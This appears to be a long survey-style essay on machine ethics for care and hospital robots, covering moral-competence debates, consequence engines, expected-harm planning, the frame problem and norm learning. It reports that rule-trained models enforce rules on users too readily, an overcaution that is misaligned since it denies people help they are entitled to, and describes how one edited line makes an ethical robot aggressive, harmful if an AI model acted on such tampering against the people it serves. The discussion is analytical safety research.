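Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in arguing that moral problems belong to particular people. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car crash. If the doctors stop treatment, Adam's father will probably die, and his organs could save three other people. If they continue, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and sleeps well.

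Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's reliance on the app shallow. They would not think the same of a man who used an app to work out his mortgage payments or took a good garage's advice about his engine, because anyone with the right skills could solve those problems for him. But Adam's decision remains his own, and any remorse he feels later will be about what he did rather than what the app calculated.

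Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it, so the same words can be profound from one speaker and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, and no face or body that could show it means what it says. Guilt could not ruin a machine's life either, so in his view its decisions are never decisions for *it* as Adam's is for Adam. He concludes that engineers could produce at best "a shallow simulacrum of ethics".

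Even if Sparrow is right, the robot can learn to take the woman into a side room. He accepts that machines' choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect, and that engineers can design machines to better meet the goals the engineers set. He thinks the ethics in those choices is the work of the designers and users.

In practice, his argument means that if the woman asks whether she should tell her mother, the robot can give her medical facts and offer to find a counsellor, but it shouldn't act like a wise old friend. Sparrow thinks his conclusions also matter for machines that are meant to recognise a moral problem and call a person, but they matter much less there, because a robot needs no moral authority to notice that a patient is crying and fetch a nurse.

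### Acting for the right reasons

A different objection comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) wanted an argument that better engineering could not defeat. As *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) explains, they thought the existing objections mostly depended on shortcomings that might not last.

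Their first argument is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules applied mechanically. Even philosophers who believe in general moral principles mostly accept that applying them takes judgement. They conclude that a computer, which only follows rules, cannot exercise moral judgement. This argument works well against a robot whose programmers write out its ethics line by line, but less well against a vision-language model. Such a model runs on fixed calculations, but it learned its moral judgements from an enormous number of examples, more as people do, rather than from a list.

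Their second argument applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. Purves and his co-authors ask how we would feel about sending to war a sociopath who obeys every rule but is unmoved by moral considerations, or a soldier who keeps to the laws of war but fights out of racial hatred. Most people would be uneasy even if neither ever killed the wrong person. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath, they argue, because it has no beliefs about what counts as a reason, and no consideration ever strikes it as important. They consider this a serious reason not to let such weapons make life-and-death decisions, but they think a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

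The argument has less force for service robots because they seldom decide who lives. Many hospitals probably employ a clerk who keeps patients' secrets only because he would otherwise lose his job, and the patients still get what they need from him. But a patient who wants company loses something if she discovers that her nephew visits every Sunday only because he hopes to inherit, even if he is always charming. The argument is therefore stronger against a companion robot than against one that hands out test results.

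In one sense, a machine can also act for the right reasons whether or not it feels anything. Suppose the reception robot has learned to lower its voice in the evening because the staff who trained it did so on the late shift. It protects the woman's privacy at seven o'clock, but for the wrong reason, because its behaviour depends on the time when it should depend on who is listening. At noon it would expose her. Engineers can test for this kind of mistake and correct it.

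### What to build and what to call it

Some of these objections should change how engineers build a service robot. Engineers need to make the planner give weight to harm, because the robot has no sympathy. They also need to look for cases where a proxy doesn't match the person's interests, and to check that the robot responds to the facts that matter. The arguments about remorse and experience affect the design little and are mainly reasons not to call the robot a moral agent.

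What a robot is called has practical effects, however. The roboticist Noel Sharkey calls words such as "humane" "linguistic Trojan horses", because a reader who accepts one for a machine also accepts the other human qualities it implies. Amanda Sharkey proposes plainer descriptions. She would describe Winfield's "minimally ethical" robots, which kept other robots out of a danger zone, as safety research. She would describe the Andersons' robot, which decides whether to remind a patient about her medicine again or report her, as a patient reminder system. A manager may well give a "moral robot" access to medical records and let it take over from the receptionist, but probably wouldn't do this with a reminder system.

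Véliz's main worry about calling a robot an "agent" is that people will blame the robot instead of its makers. This is a good reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't show that the robot should have fewer moral capacities.

Sharkey also reports a proposal by the computer scientist Keith Miller and his colleagues that a machine should be called "ethical" only if it can sense its surroundings, measure how acceptable a situation is, and reprogram itself to do better next time. The proposal is partly about how to use the word, but it would also affect how a machine is built. A robot that rewrote its own programming after every mistake would be harder to test in advance, so a hospital might reasonably prefer one that didn't qualify.

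Sharkey thinks limiting where robots work is more responsible than trying to make them ethical. She would keep them out of roles that require moral understanding, including the care of children and older people, and she thinks even a robot bartender might have to make moral decisions when a customer has drunk too much. Her argument rests mostly on what robots could do when she wrote, before vision-language models, and parts of it are out of date. Her point about perception is better founded: a robot among people has to interpret a social situation from its own sensors as it happens, while a medical advice program works from information that people type in.

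### Competence and performance in language models

Researchers who study language models have made the question about right reasons testable. In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini, May and others from Google DeepMind and several universities ask how to tell moral competence from mere moral performance. Their definition of competence does not mention feelings, so a moral zombie could meet it.

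According to UAB's account of the paper, existing tests cannot establish competence because models have seen nearly every published moral test, along with the commentary on it, so a good answer may come from memory. Haas and her co-authors want new questions that a model cannot answer by resembling a familiar case. One of their questions involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Models are also brittle. In one instance, they gave substantially different, and sometimes opposite, answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words.

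The paper's remedy is to run each scenario many times, varying both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but much less so when the lie protects her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester could do the same with the reception robot by changing the colour of the chairs, then the number of people in them, then whether the woman has said that her sister may hear everything. A competent robot would ignore the first change and respond to the other two. These tests can't settle which norms are right in a given culture, and the paper suggests that this may take a global effort to develop local evaluations.

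There is already evidence that language models' moral competence depends on how a case is presented. *Language Model Moral Competence*, from MINT, a research laboratory for machine intelligence and normative theory, summarises two experiments by Kilov and colleagues. On standard published cases, models generally did better than people without expertise, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five dimensions of moral competence. The researchers then wrote new cases that mixed the morally important facts with irrelevant ones and avoided moral language. On these, several models did significantly worse than people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became much worse at picking out what mattered. Both models are old, and their successors are far more capable. But a waiting room is more like the second experiment, because a robot there would have to notice for itself that the colleague by the window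 is morally relevant.

May said in April 2026 that he did not believe current AI systems had moral competence, though future ones might. Lazar is more optimistic. He thinks models are already good at recognising and understanding reasons, which he calls analytical competence. He distinguishes this from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on those reasons. He also asks whether a machine that makes sound moral judgements without feeling anything would refute sentimentalism, the view that moral judgement depends on emotion. If researchers instead found that the machine relied on internal states that work like emotions, sentimentalists could cite the result as support.

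### Could machines reason better than people?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin claimed early on that military robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers, because they need not protect themselves, have no fear or anger to cloud their judgement, and do not force what they see to fit what they expected. Some of these advantages carry over to a hospital, where a robot does not get short-tempered at four in the morning or gossip about patients in the canteen. But they mostly make the robot consistent, including when it misreads a situation. A tired nurse who knows that the man by the window works with the patient may protect the patient better than a robot that does not know this.

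Lazar makes the stronger claim that current models are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". According to UAB, recent studies found that ordinary people often prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a person's, and even to that of the Ethicist column in *The New York Times*.

People may prefer an answer because it is well written, though. Scientific American reported that Christian Terwiesch, who co-wrote a study comparing AI advice with the Ethicist's, finds it hard to separate the appeal of the advice from its delivery. May objects that people who talk of AI "moral expertise" assume an ability that nobody yet has tests for. Kilov and his colleagues compare moral judgement with mathematics, where a system that perfectly predicted people's answers would also reproduce their mistakes. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing evaluations may not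 adequately assess the moral reasoning models need in real use.

Lazar's claim is plausible for written cases, but good reasoning doesn't guarantee good conduct. Sparrow sees little evidence that ethics teachers behave better than other people, and Lazar himself says that a doctorate in moral philosophy is not the most direct route to becoming a better person. His own research gives an example of this gap in models. He and his colleagues argue that training models to obey rules has made them enforce rules on their users too readily, even absurd or unjust ones. A reception robot with this fault could write an excellent essay on medical confidentiality and still make the woman state her diagnosis aloud at the desk because the check-in procedure requires it.

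## Predicting the consequences of an action

A reception robot can't keep a diagnosis private unless it can predict who will overhear it. Roboticists have mostly worked on predicting simpler harms, such as falls and collisions. Their most direct approach is the consequence engine, a simulation inside a robot that predicts the outcome of each possible next action before the robot chooses one. Winfield, Blum and Liu built one for a small wheeled robot and described it in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). They were responding to the argument from harm, which Wallach and Allen had restated in their book *Moral Machines*.

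### How the consequence engine works

Winfield and colleagues begin by imagining a robot and a person both moving towards a deep, dangerous hole. The robot's sensors detect the hole, and it can respond in four ways. The engine simulates each response in turn and scores the outcome for the robot and for the person, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. A slow collision scores 4, because it is unsafe but probably not very harmful.

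| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls into the hole |

A short rule then picks the action. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here that means going right and bumping into her before she reaches the hole. The engine passes the chosen action to the robot's ordinary controller, which carries it out, and half a second later the process starts again.

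The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of events in each half-second. Each simulation covered the next ten seconds, so the simulator could test about 30 possible actions every half-second. The robots travelled at most a metre in ten seconds.

In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), Winfield describes the engine as a "governor" that runs alongside the controller and only blocks bad actions. This is enough for a robot that only has to avoid doing harm. A robot that rescues people also has to move towards them, so the engine in the experiments gave extra weight to actions that brought the robot closer to anyone in danger. The robot could still choose only from a list of movements to points on a grid, so it could not shout a warning.

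The rule also gives the person's safety absolute priority over the robot's. A robot that followed it would drive into the hole to lower a person's danger score from 2 to 1. This might be acceptable if the robot is cheap and few other people are likely to need help, but the robot couldn't help anyone else while it was stuck in the hole.

### One in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second small robot, which could avoid obstacles but could not sense the hole, played the person. The robot with the engine depended on an overhead tracking system for each robot's position and on a laptop, connected by Wi-Fi, to run the simulation.

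On its own, the robot reached its goal in every run without entering the hole. In the next trial, the stand-in for the person headed straight for the hole. Each time, the robot left its route and got in the way, which triggered the stand-in's obstacle avoidance and sent it in a safe direction. The robot then continued toward its own goal.

The researchers then added a second stand-in for a person, so that two were heading for the hole from the same distance. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that in 33 runs the robot saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had enough time to save at least one, but in the failed runs it set off towards one stand-in, detected that the other was in danger too, changed direction, and reached neither in time. The engine started afresh every half-second with no memory of its last choice, so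 nothing kept the robot on course. Even the successes depended on luck, because small differences in position and timing sometimes led the engine to detect one danger before the other.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought ethicists should choose it, not engineers. It is reasonable to leave the question of whom to save to ethicists, but engineers can see without their help that the robot should pick someone and stick with the choice. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots did this, choosing at random when the harms were equal.

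The experiments show that even a simple robot can predict and prevent a harm in real time, but they are weak evidence about robots among people. The engine predicted each stand-in's path as a straight line at constant speed, which was nearly right for these machines but would not be for a toddler. The stand-ins also always turned aside when something blocked their way, whereas a determined patient might walk round the robot.

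### A humanoid with three laws

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the idea to NAO, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. They added an Ethical Layer, which checks the controller's proposed actions about once a second. For the experiments, it followed Asimov's three laws. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless this would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless this would break either of the others.

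A second NAO played the person, and one of two small tables marked a dangerous place. The Ethical Layer worked out which table the "person" was heading for from the direction it faced. It then considered up to five destinations for its own robot: the two tables and three points where it might intercept the other NAO. For each destination, it predicted where both robots would end up and calculated the person's safety as

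safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the person's final distance in metres from the dangerous place. The score is about 0.08 at the dangerous place itself, 0.5 at a distance of 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If it was 0.75 or lower, the layer ignored everything else. Above that, it also counted the robot's own safety and whether the robot was obeying an order.

The robot behaved as Asimov's laws require. It avoided the dangerous table when it had no other reason to go there, but went when ordered to. It also approached the danger to stop the other NAO from getting there, and when it had orders to go elsewhere, it stopped the other NAO first and then carried out the order. Asimov's ranking of obedience above self-preservation is not obviously a good one for a hospital, where any visitor could order an expensive robot to damage itself by going down the stairs.

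The layer also overrode the controller only when the best action scored at least 0.2 more than the next best. This threshold was meant to prevent pointless switching, and it might reduce it. But if two people were in equal danger, neither rescue would score 0.2 more than the other, and the robot might carry on with its errand.

### The competitive and the aggressive robot

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, where a player guesses which cup hides a ball. They used two large response buttons instead of cups, one of them correct. One robot knew which button was correct, but the NAO robot playing the human did not.

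The robot could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either one. It assumed that the human would follow its advice. For each action, it calculated a score for the human and a score for itself, both of which rose with distance from the wrong button. The three versions of the robot differed only in how a single line of code used these scores:

- ethical: value = human's score
- competitive: value = robot's score
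- aggressive: value = −(human's score)

When the human headed for the wrong button, the ethical robot waved its arms and pointed to the correct one. The competitive robot went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did, and sometimes blocked her way. The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button whenever the human was about to choose correctly, although it gained nothing by doing so.

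Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is unsurprising, since helping and harming need the same predictions. They still conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about building ethical decisions into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They consider encrypting the rules or having the robot check them with a secure server, but expect determined hackers to bypass both.

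This conclusion depends on what the robot is compared with. A robot that can't predict what people will do is harder to turn against them, but it is less useful, and companies want robots that can anticipate their customers. A care robot might already predict that a confused resident will follow it anywhere, because it needs to do so to guide him to lunch. It would keep that ability without its ethical rules. The finding is therefore a good reason to protect the line of code that determines whose interests count, but a weaker reason to leave it out.

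### A bowl of hot soup

Winfield's engine made a single prediction for each action. A robot among people usually has to consider several possible outcomes, and the standard method is to calculate expected harm. The robot multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results for everyone affected.

Suppose a robot is carrying hot soup across a care home's dining room to a woman at the far table. A boy is sitting on the floor beside the shortest route, and an old man with a walking frame is in the only other aisle. The robot can go past the boy, take the other aisle, or stop and wait for someone to move the boy. On a ten-point scale, a scald for the boy might have a severity of 8, a fall for the man 9, and a cold lunch for the woman 1.

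| Action | Chance boy is scalded | Chance man falls | Chance lunch is cold | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go past the boy | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 |
| Take the other aisle | 0 | 2% | 10% | 0.02 × 9 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.28 |
| Stop and wait | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 |

The robot should go past the boy. But if he stands up and looks ready to run, the chance of a scald might rise to 5%. The expected harm of going past him is then 0.05 × 8 = 0.40, and the robot should wait. The better choice changes at 2.5%, so the robot has to distinguish a 2% risk from a 3% risk by looking at the boy. Nobody knows how to estimate the probabilities that precisely.

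A more cautious robot could ignore the probabilities and choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It would always wait, because a cold lunch is better than a scald or a fall. Stenseke (2023) points out in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* that this rule takes about as long to compute as minimising expected harm, but that the two differ greatly morally. The cautious robot would rarely scald anyone, but it would also rarely deliver hot soup in a busy dining room. Minimising expected harm also makes a moral assumption, that enough cold lunches can outweigh a scalded child.

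### Which consequences, and how far ahead

The answer also depends on which harms the designers list. If they leave out the woman's lunch, waiting has an expected harm of zero, so the robot will wait whenever there is the slightest risk. If they include only physical injury, the robot will ignore the embarrassment it causes an old man by herding him out of the aisle in front of his friends.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) think that a robot's model of people only needs to be as complex as the robot's job requires. They mention the nursing robot RIBA, which uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable someone is while it lifts them out of bed. This is sensible for a robot that only lifts people. A robot that also talks to them would need to predict shame, boredom and fear, which are much harder than comfort to estimate from the position of someone's limbs.

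A robot may also be unable to detect a fact that determines how much harm its action would do. For example, hot soup does more harm than cold soup when spilled, but an ordinary camera can't reliably tell them apart. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied this problem with a robot arm doing cooking tasks. Adding touch or heat sensing made the arm safer but also more cautious.

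It is also unclear how far ahead the robot should predict. Ten seconds was enough for Winfield's robot to detect an approaching fall, but it would not be enough to predict that lunch will be cold or that someone will slip an hour later on soup the robot has spilled. However, predictions get worse the further ahead they go. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of robots and other systems that learn to predict, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that errors can accumulate from one predicted step to the next.

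Wang and colleagues also describe how a planner can favour actions whose results it predicts too optimistically. If the soup robot's estimates of harm are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, it will tend to pick an action whose harm it has underestimated, because it picks the one with the lowest predicted harm. A robot whose predictions are fairly accurate on average can therefore still make bad choices.

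### The frame problem

An old puzzle in AI called the frame problem underlies these difficulties. *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality* (Malle, 2015) describes it as the difficulty of choosing an action by computing all its relevant consequences. Much of the trouble is in telling which consequences are relevant. When the robot moves past the boy, the soup sloshes, the air stirs, a shadow crosses the wall and the woman's lunch gets closer. A robot that had to examine every effect before dismissing it would never reach the table, whereas a person ignores the shadow without thinking about it.

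Winfield's robot did not have to work out what was relevant because the researchers had already decided that only the hole, the goal and the other robots were, but nobody can decide this in advance for a whole care home.

Malle replies that people don't compute all the relevant consequences either. They act on limited information, learn from their mistakes, and build up habits, scripts (familiar sequences of events, such as serving a meal) and predictive models. These usually work because the physical world is highly predictable, and norms, roles and other people's habits make the social world fairly predictable too. People think harder only when a case clearly differs from the usual one. Malle suggests that robots could do the same.

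The frame problem need not make robot decisions impossible. A soup-serving robot could follow its script on most days and simulate consequences only when something unusual happens, such as a child appearing on the floor. But it has to recognise that the situation is unusual. A linen cart programmed to recognise only obstacles would treat a patient lying in the corridor as a slightly unusual obstacle and follow its script for going around it. A smaller version of the frame problem therefore remains, which is detecting when the script no longer applies.

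Malle's comparison also relies on learning from mistakes, which is harder to accept in a robot than in a person. A new waiter may spill soup on a customer once and be more careful afterwards, but a care home can't let a robot injure residents while it learns to serve hot food safely.

### Too many futures to calculate

Even if a robot knew which facts were relevant, it might have too much to calculate. Allen, Wallach and Smit conceded in 2006 that no program could trace an action's consequences indefinitely. Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, describes the difficulty precisely using complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

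He starts with an imaginary robot that has a perfect oracle, which can give the moral value of any action's outcome in one step. Choosing one action from ten takes only ten queries. But actions affect each other, so stopping and turning might each be harmless alone, while stopping and then turning tips the bowl. To find the best plan, the robot has to query every combination, and n possible actions give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. Order matters too, and counting every possible order makes the number grow roughly as fast as n factorial (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

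With four possible actions, the robot has 15 combinations to check, or 64 ordered plans if the order of actions matters. With ten actions, it has 1,023 combinations or 9,864,100 ordered plans. Winfield's engine runs about 60 simulations a second, so checking all the ordered plans for ten actions would take around 46 hours.

Real robots must work out causes and effects for themselves. A common tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events affect the probability of which others. Calculating exact probabilities in such a network, or even approximating them, is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast for every large network. If the robot can see only part of its surroundings and must consider an unlimited future, finding the best strategy is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case.

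In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten manager has to divide a few babysitters among a larger number of children, any of whom may get into mischief while nobody is watching. A robot that watches over twenty sleeping residents in a care home at night has much the same problem. In general, computing the best schedule is intractable, and so is computing one guaranteed to come close to the best.

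Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right, but a robot that serves soup doesn't need to be perfect. His results mostly concern the worst cases, and a robot with three possible actions can compare them almost instantly. People face the same limits. As Stenseke notes, classic consequentialists such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill offered their principle as a standard for judging actions, not as a calculation to perform before each one.

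The results still matter to engineers because they show that every working robot will have to simplify. It may consider fewer actions, look less far ahead or ignore some causes. Stenseke warns that a simplified model may get the causes wrong. If the soup robot leaves the man with the walking frame out of its model, it will decide sooner, but the other aisle will look safer than it is. Designers therefore need to justify what they leave out on grounds other than speed.

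### Learned predictions

Winfield's team programmed their robot's simulated world by hand. Many newer robots use a world model, which learns from recorded experience to predict what will happen after an action. According to another survey, *World Models* (2026), one attraction of these models for robotics is that a robot can compare possible actions before carrying one out. The consequence engine is based on the same idea, but a world model doesn't require anyone to describe the dining room in advance.

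*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent successor, a system for robot arms. An AI model proposes a sequence of 16 movement commands and generates a few rough pictures of what the scene would look like afterwards. A much smaller network, Safe-Guard, estimates the risk from these pictures, the current camera views and the commands. If the risk is too high, the arm backs away and the model proposes another sequence. The check takes 32 milliseconds but covers only about the next second.

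To train Safe-Guard, Shan and colleagues deliberately altered good movements, mostly in simulation, so that the arm hit the table, dropped things or moved a knife towards a model of a hand. They collected about 25,000 labelled examples. Robots can learn from such mistakes without harming people, which partly answers the worry about Malle's comparison.

In 400 simulated trials on familiar tasks, Safe-Guard reduced the share with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. On tasks that were new to it, the share fell from 29.8% to 17.3%. On a real arm in deliberately dangerous situations, hazards fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs. Backing away more often explained only part of the improvement. In one set of simulated trials, 21.3% were hazardous without any check, 18.8% when the arm backed away at random, and 6.3% when it backed away equally often on Safe-Guard's advice.

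Shan and colleagues also asked ten general-purpose AI models to predict whether a planned movement would cause a hazard. The models received the camera views, the robot's position and an explanation of the commands, but no predicted pictures. Guessing would have scored 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.3%, GPT-6 Astra 72.5% and the best of the ten 73.0%, while Safe-Guard scored 94.2%. With more information and some examples, the best general model reached 81.0%. The comparison favours Safe-Guard because it had trained on the same kinds of hazards. When the scene contained a knife and a hand, the general models tended to react to the knife rather than to where the hand was, so they could recognise a dangerous object and still be poor at predicting whether it would hurt anyone.

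Learned predictions can also be confidently wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model for a simulated car and then added a slippery patch that made the car go one and a half times as fast. One existing safety method compares the predictions of several models and becomes cautious when they disagree. In this test the predictions agreed but were all wrong, and the car crashed.

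Cao and Bansal's own method compares each prediction with what the sensors then detect. When recent errors are larger, it allows for a wider range of outcomes and assumes the worst of them. This is a sensible compromise between expected harm and the cautious rule under which the robot never delivers the soup, because the robot becomes very cautious only when its predictions start to fail. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) independently supports using such errors as a warning sign, having found that mismatches between predicted and actual events often accompanied failed grasps and blocked movements.

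Cao and Bansal tested the method on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, and on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the method prevented twice as many failed throws as the best rival method. But the method reacts to errors after they appear, so it can't guarantee safety.

Both systems deal with physical accidents and respond to danger mainly by pulling the arm back. That works when the arm is holding a tomato, but a robot that has lifted a resident halfway out of bed can't make her safe by letting go and backing away. It also has to predict what will happen to her if it stops.

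## Knowing which norms apply

Suppose a care-home robot delivering towels comes to a closed bathroom door. It can predict that if it opens the door, its cameras will face a resident standing at the washbasin in her underwear, but it needs more than that prediction to decide whether to go in. If a carer helping her wash has just called for a towel, the robot should go in. If nobody has called, it should knock and perhaps leave the towels outside.

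Repeating a remark raises the same problem. Over breakfast, the resident tells the robot that her chest hurts and that she can't stand her son-in-law. The robot can predict who will learn what if it passes these remarks on. It also has to know that it should tell the nurse about the chest pain but not tell the daughter about the complaint.

Even if a robot counts embarrassment as a harm, it needs to know the norms to predict when someone will be embarrassed. If a robot enters a resident's room without knocking, she is embarrassed largely because people in her community knock and expect others to knock. She may feel no embarrassment when a doctor examines her. A robot can also violate a norm without consequences she will ever notice, for example by reading her diary while it dusts her desk.

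### Norms and goals

In their 2019 paper on norm competence, Malle and colleagues set two conditions for a community's norm. Enough people must follow it, and they must demand that others follow it too. Queueing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a common preference, because the many people who do so don't demand it of each other.

The demand also distinguishes a norm from a goal. The robot's goal is to get the towels into the bathroom, and whoever set that goal can cancel it. The norm of knocking comes from the community and applies whether the robot is bringing towels or collecting laundry.

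The planner has to combine the robot's goals with the norms that apply. In Malle and colleagues' scheme, a prescription (something one must do) creates a new goal, a permission lets the robot continue with a goal it already has, and a prohibition stops it. Checking every possible action against every norm could take far too long, so they suggest that the robot first compare its goal with the few prescriptions for its current setting and, if none matches, ask somebody.

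They also distinguish complying with a norm from merely behaving as it requires. An agent complies only if it knows that people follow and demand the behaviour, and acts for that reason. An engineer could make knocking part of the robot's routine for opening doors. That robot would treat residents politely, but it would also knock on the linen cupboard, and it might wait for an answer from a woman unconscious on the floor.

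### Strength and context

Norms also vary in strength. In English, people can suggest or require an action, or frown on or forbid one. Four studies by Malle in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* found that people largely agree on how to rank such expressions by strength. A robot needs these grades because it will sometimes have to break one norm to keep another, and it should usually break the weaker one.

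A robot can store a norm as a relation between an action and a context, with a number for the norm's strength. On the scale that Malle and colleagues describe, 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed. But a single number can mislead, because 0.5 might mean that everyone considers an action such as knocking optional, or that half the community requires it and the other half forbids it. The proposal therefore adds an interval around the number to show how uncertain the estimate is.

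Most norms belong to particular settings. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, reports an experiment in which 100 people looked at pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a boardroom, and typed what one was allowed, forbidden or supposed to do there. Of the seven actions that people most often said one was supposed to do in each of eight scenes, 95% came up for only one scene, compared with 84% for permitted actions. *Cognitive properties of norm representations* (2021) also reports that people recall norms quickly and for specific contexts, more so for prescriptions than for prohibitions.

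A robot could identify the setting first and then recall its norms, or it could react to separate features, such as a closed door or somebody else's phone, and rely on the right features occurring together. *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents* (Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil, 2015) explored both models without settling on either. The feature-by-feature approach seems safer in a care home, where a bedroom can become a treatment room in a minute. But the robot must notice the right features, and in 2019 Malle and his co-authors thought machines could not yet recognise who was doing what to whom, and in what role. Vision-language models have since become much better at this, though they are still not reliable.

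### Evidence of a norm

Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence from which people learn norms: explicit instruction, other people's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval. All four have gaps. People seldom state their norms aloud. Observers learn little about prohibitions, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing visible. They can also mistake a desire for a norm. On a hot day at the beach, many people queue for ice cream and eat it, but only the queueing follows a norm. One clue is that people queue even though everyone would rather be served at once.

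Disapproval is clearer evidence of a norm, but a robot that relies on it must first see someone break the norm, or break it itself. People would not want a robot to learn by trial and error which bathroom doors it may open. Malle and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a starting set of legal, moral and social norms for its job and letting it add to them by watching and asking. This plan is sensible, but it still requires someone to write the starting set.

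### Learning from uncertain evidence

Sarathy and his co-authors developed a method for learning norms from observation. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that can represent ignorance. The theory assigns two numbers to a claim. *Belief* is the support that the evidence gives to the claim, and *plausibility* is 1 minus the support it gives to the opposite claim. A robot with no evidence about a norm starts with a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, written [0, 1], whereas with ordinary probability it would have to start with a guess, perhaps 50%. The interval narrows as evidence arrives.

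Sarathy and colleagues write a norm as

D_C^[α, β] A

where D is "obligatory", "forbidden" or "permissible", C is the context, A is the action, α is the belief and β is the plausibility. In one of their examples, being quiet in a library is obligatory with an interval of [0.9, 1], while talking there is forbidden with an interval of [0.3, 0.6], which is much weaker.

For each new observation *d*, the robot first calculates how well it supports the norm *N*:

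Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

Pl(N | d) = Pl(N ∩ d) / [Pl(N ∩ d) + Bel(d \ N)]

Here N ∩ d means that both hold, and d \ N means that the observation holds but the norm does not. The robot then mixes the results with what it believed before:

new Bel(N) = p₁ × old Bel(N) + p₂ × Bel(N | d)

new Pl(N) = p₁ × old Pl(N) + p₂ × Pl(N | d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, and a larger p₂ makes the robot learn faster. If an observation is clear and its source is fully reliable, Bel(N | d) and Pl(N | d) are both 1 when the observation supports the norm and both 0 when it counts against the norm.

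Suppose the towel robot is learning whether entering a resident's room without knocking is permissible, and p₂ is 0.1. It watches five carers walk straight in and a sixth knock first.

| Evidence so far | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One carer walks in | 0.10 | 1 |
| Five carers walk in | 0.41 | 1 |
| A sixth carer knocks | 0.37 | 0.90 |

The robot now favours walking in. Its calculation is correct, but it is based on what hurried carers do, which may not be what residents are owed. Sarathy and colleagues treat a person's behaviour as a sign that she endorses it, so someone sitting quietly in a library counts as endorsing quiet. This assumption is risky in a care home. By Malle's definition, a norm needs people to demand the behaviour as well as follow it, and watching six carers at a door shows only what people do. The method lets designers give each source a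 different weight, so they could count a resident's answer for more than a carer's habit. They would have to make that choice themselves, because the mathematics does not determine whose view matters more.

To test the method, Sarathy and colleagues used survey answers from a second experiment, in which 360 people judged whether particular actions were permitted, prescribed or prohibited in the pictured scenes. Two simulated agents received these answers as observations while moving from a library into a boardroom. One agent always had certain information about which room it was in, while the other's information was uncertain near the doorway, so it counted some of the evidence towards both rooms.

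In the survey, 42% of people thought talking was permitted in the library, and everyone thought it was permitted in the boardroom. The agent that knew where it was ended with an interval of [0.27, 0.64] for talking in the library, which includes the surveyed figure of 0.42. The confused agent learned the boardroom's norm for the library and ended with [0.57, 0.78], which is too high. Its interval was also narrower because it had used more observations, so it was more confident in its wrong estimate. A care robot that can't tell whether a bedroom is being used as a treatment room could make the same mistake.

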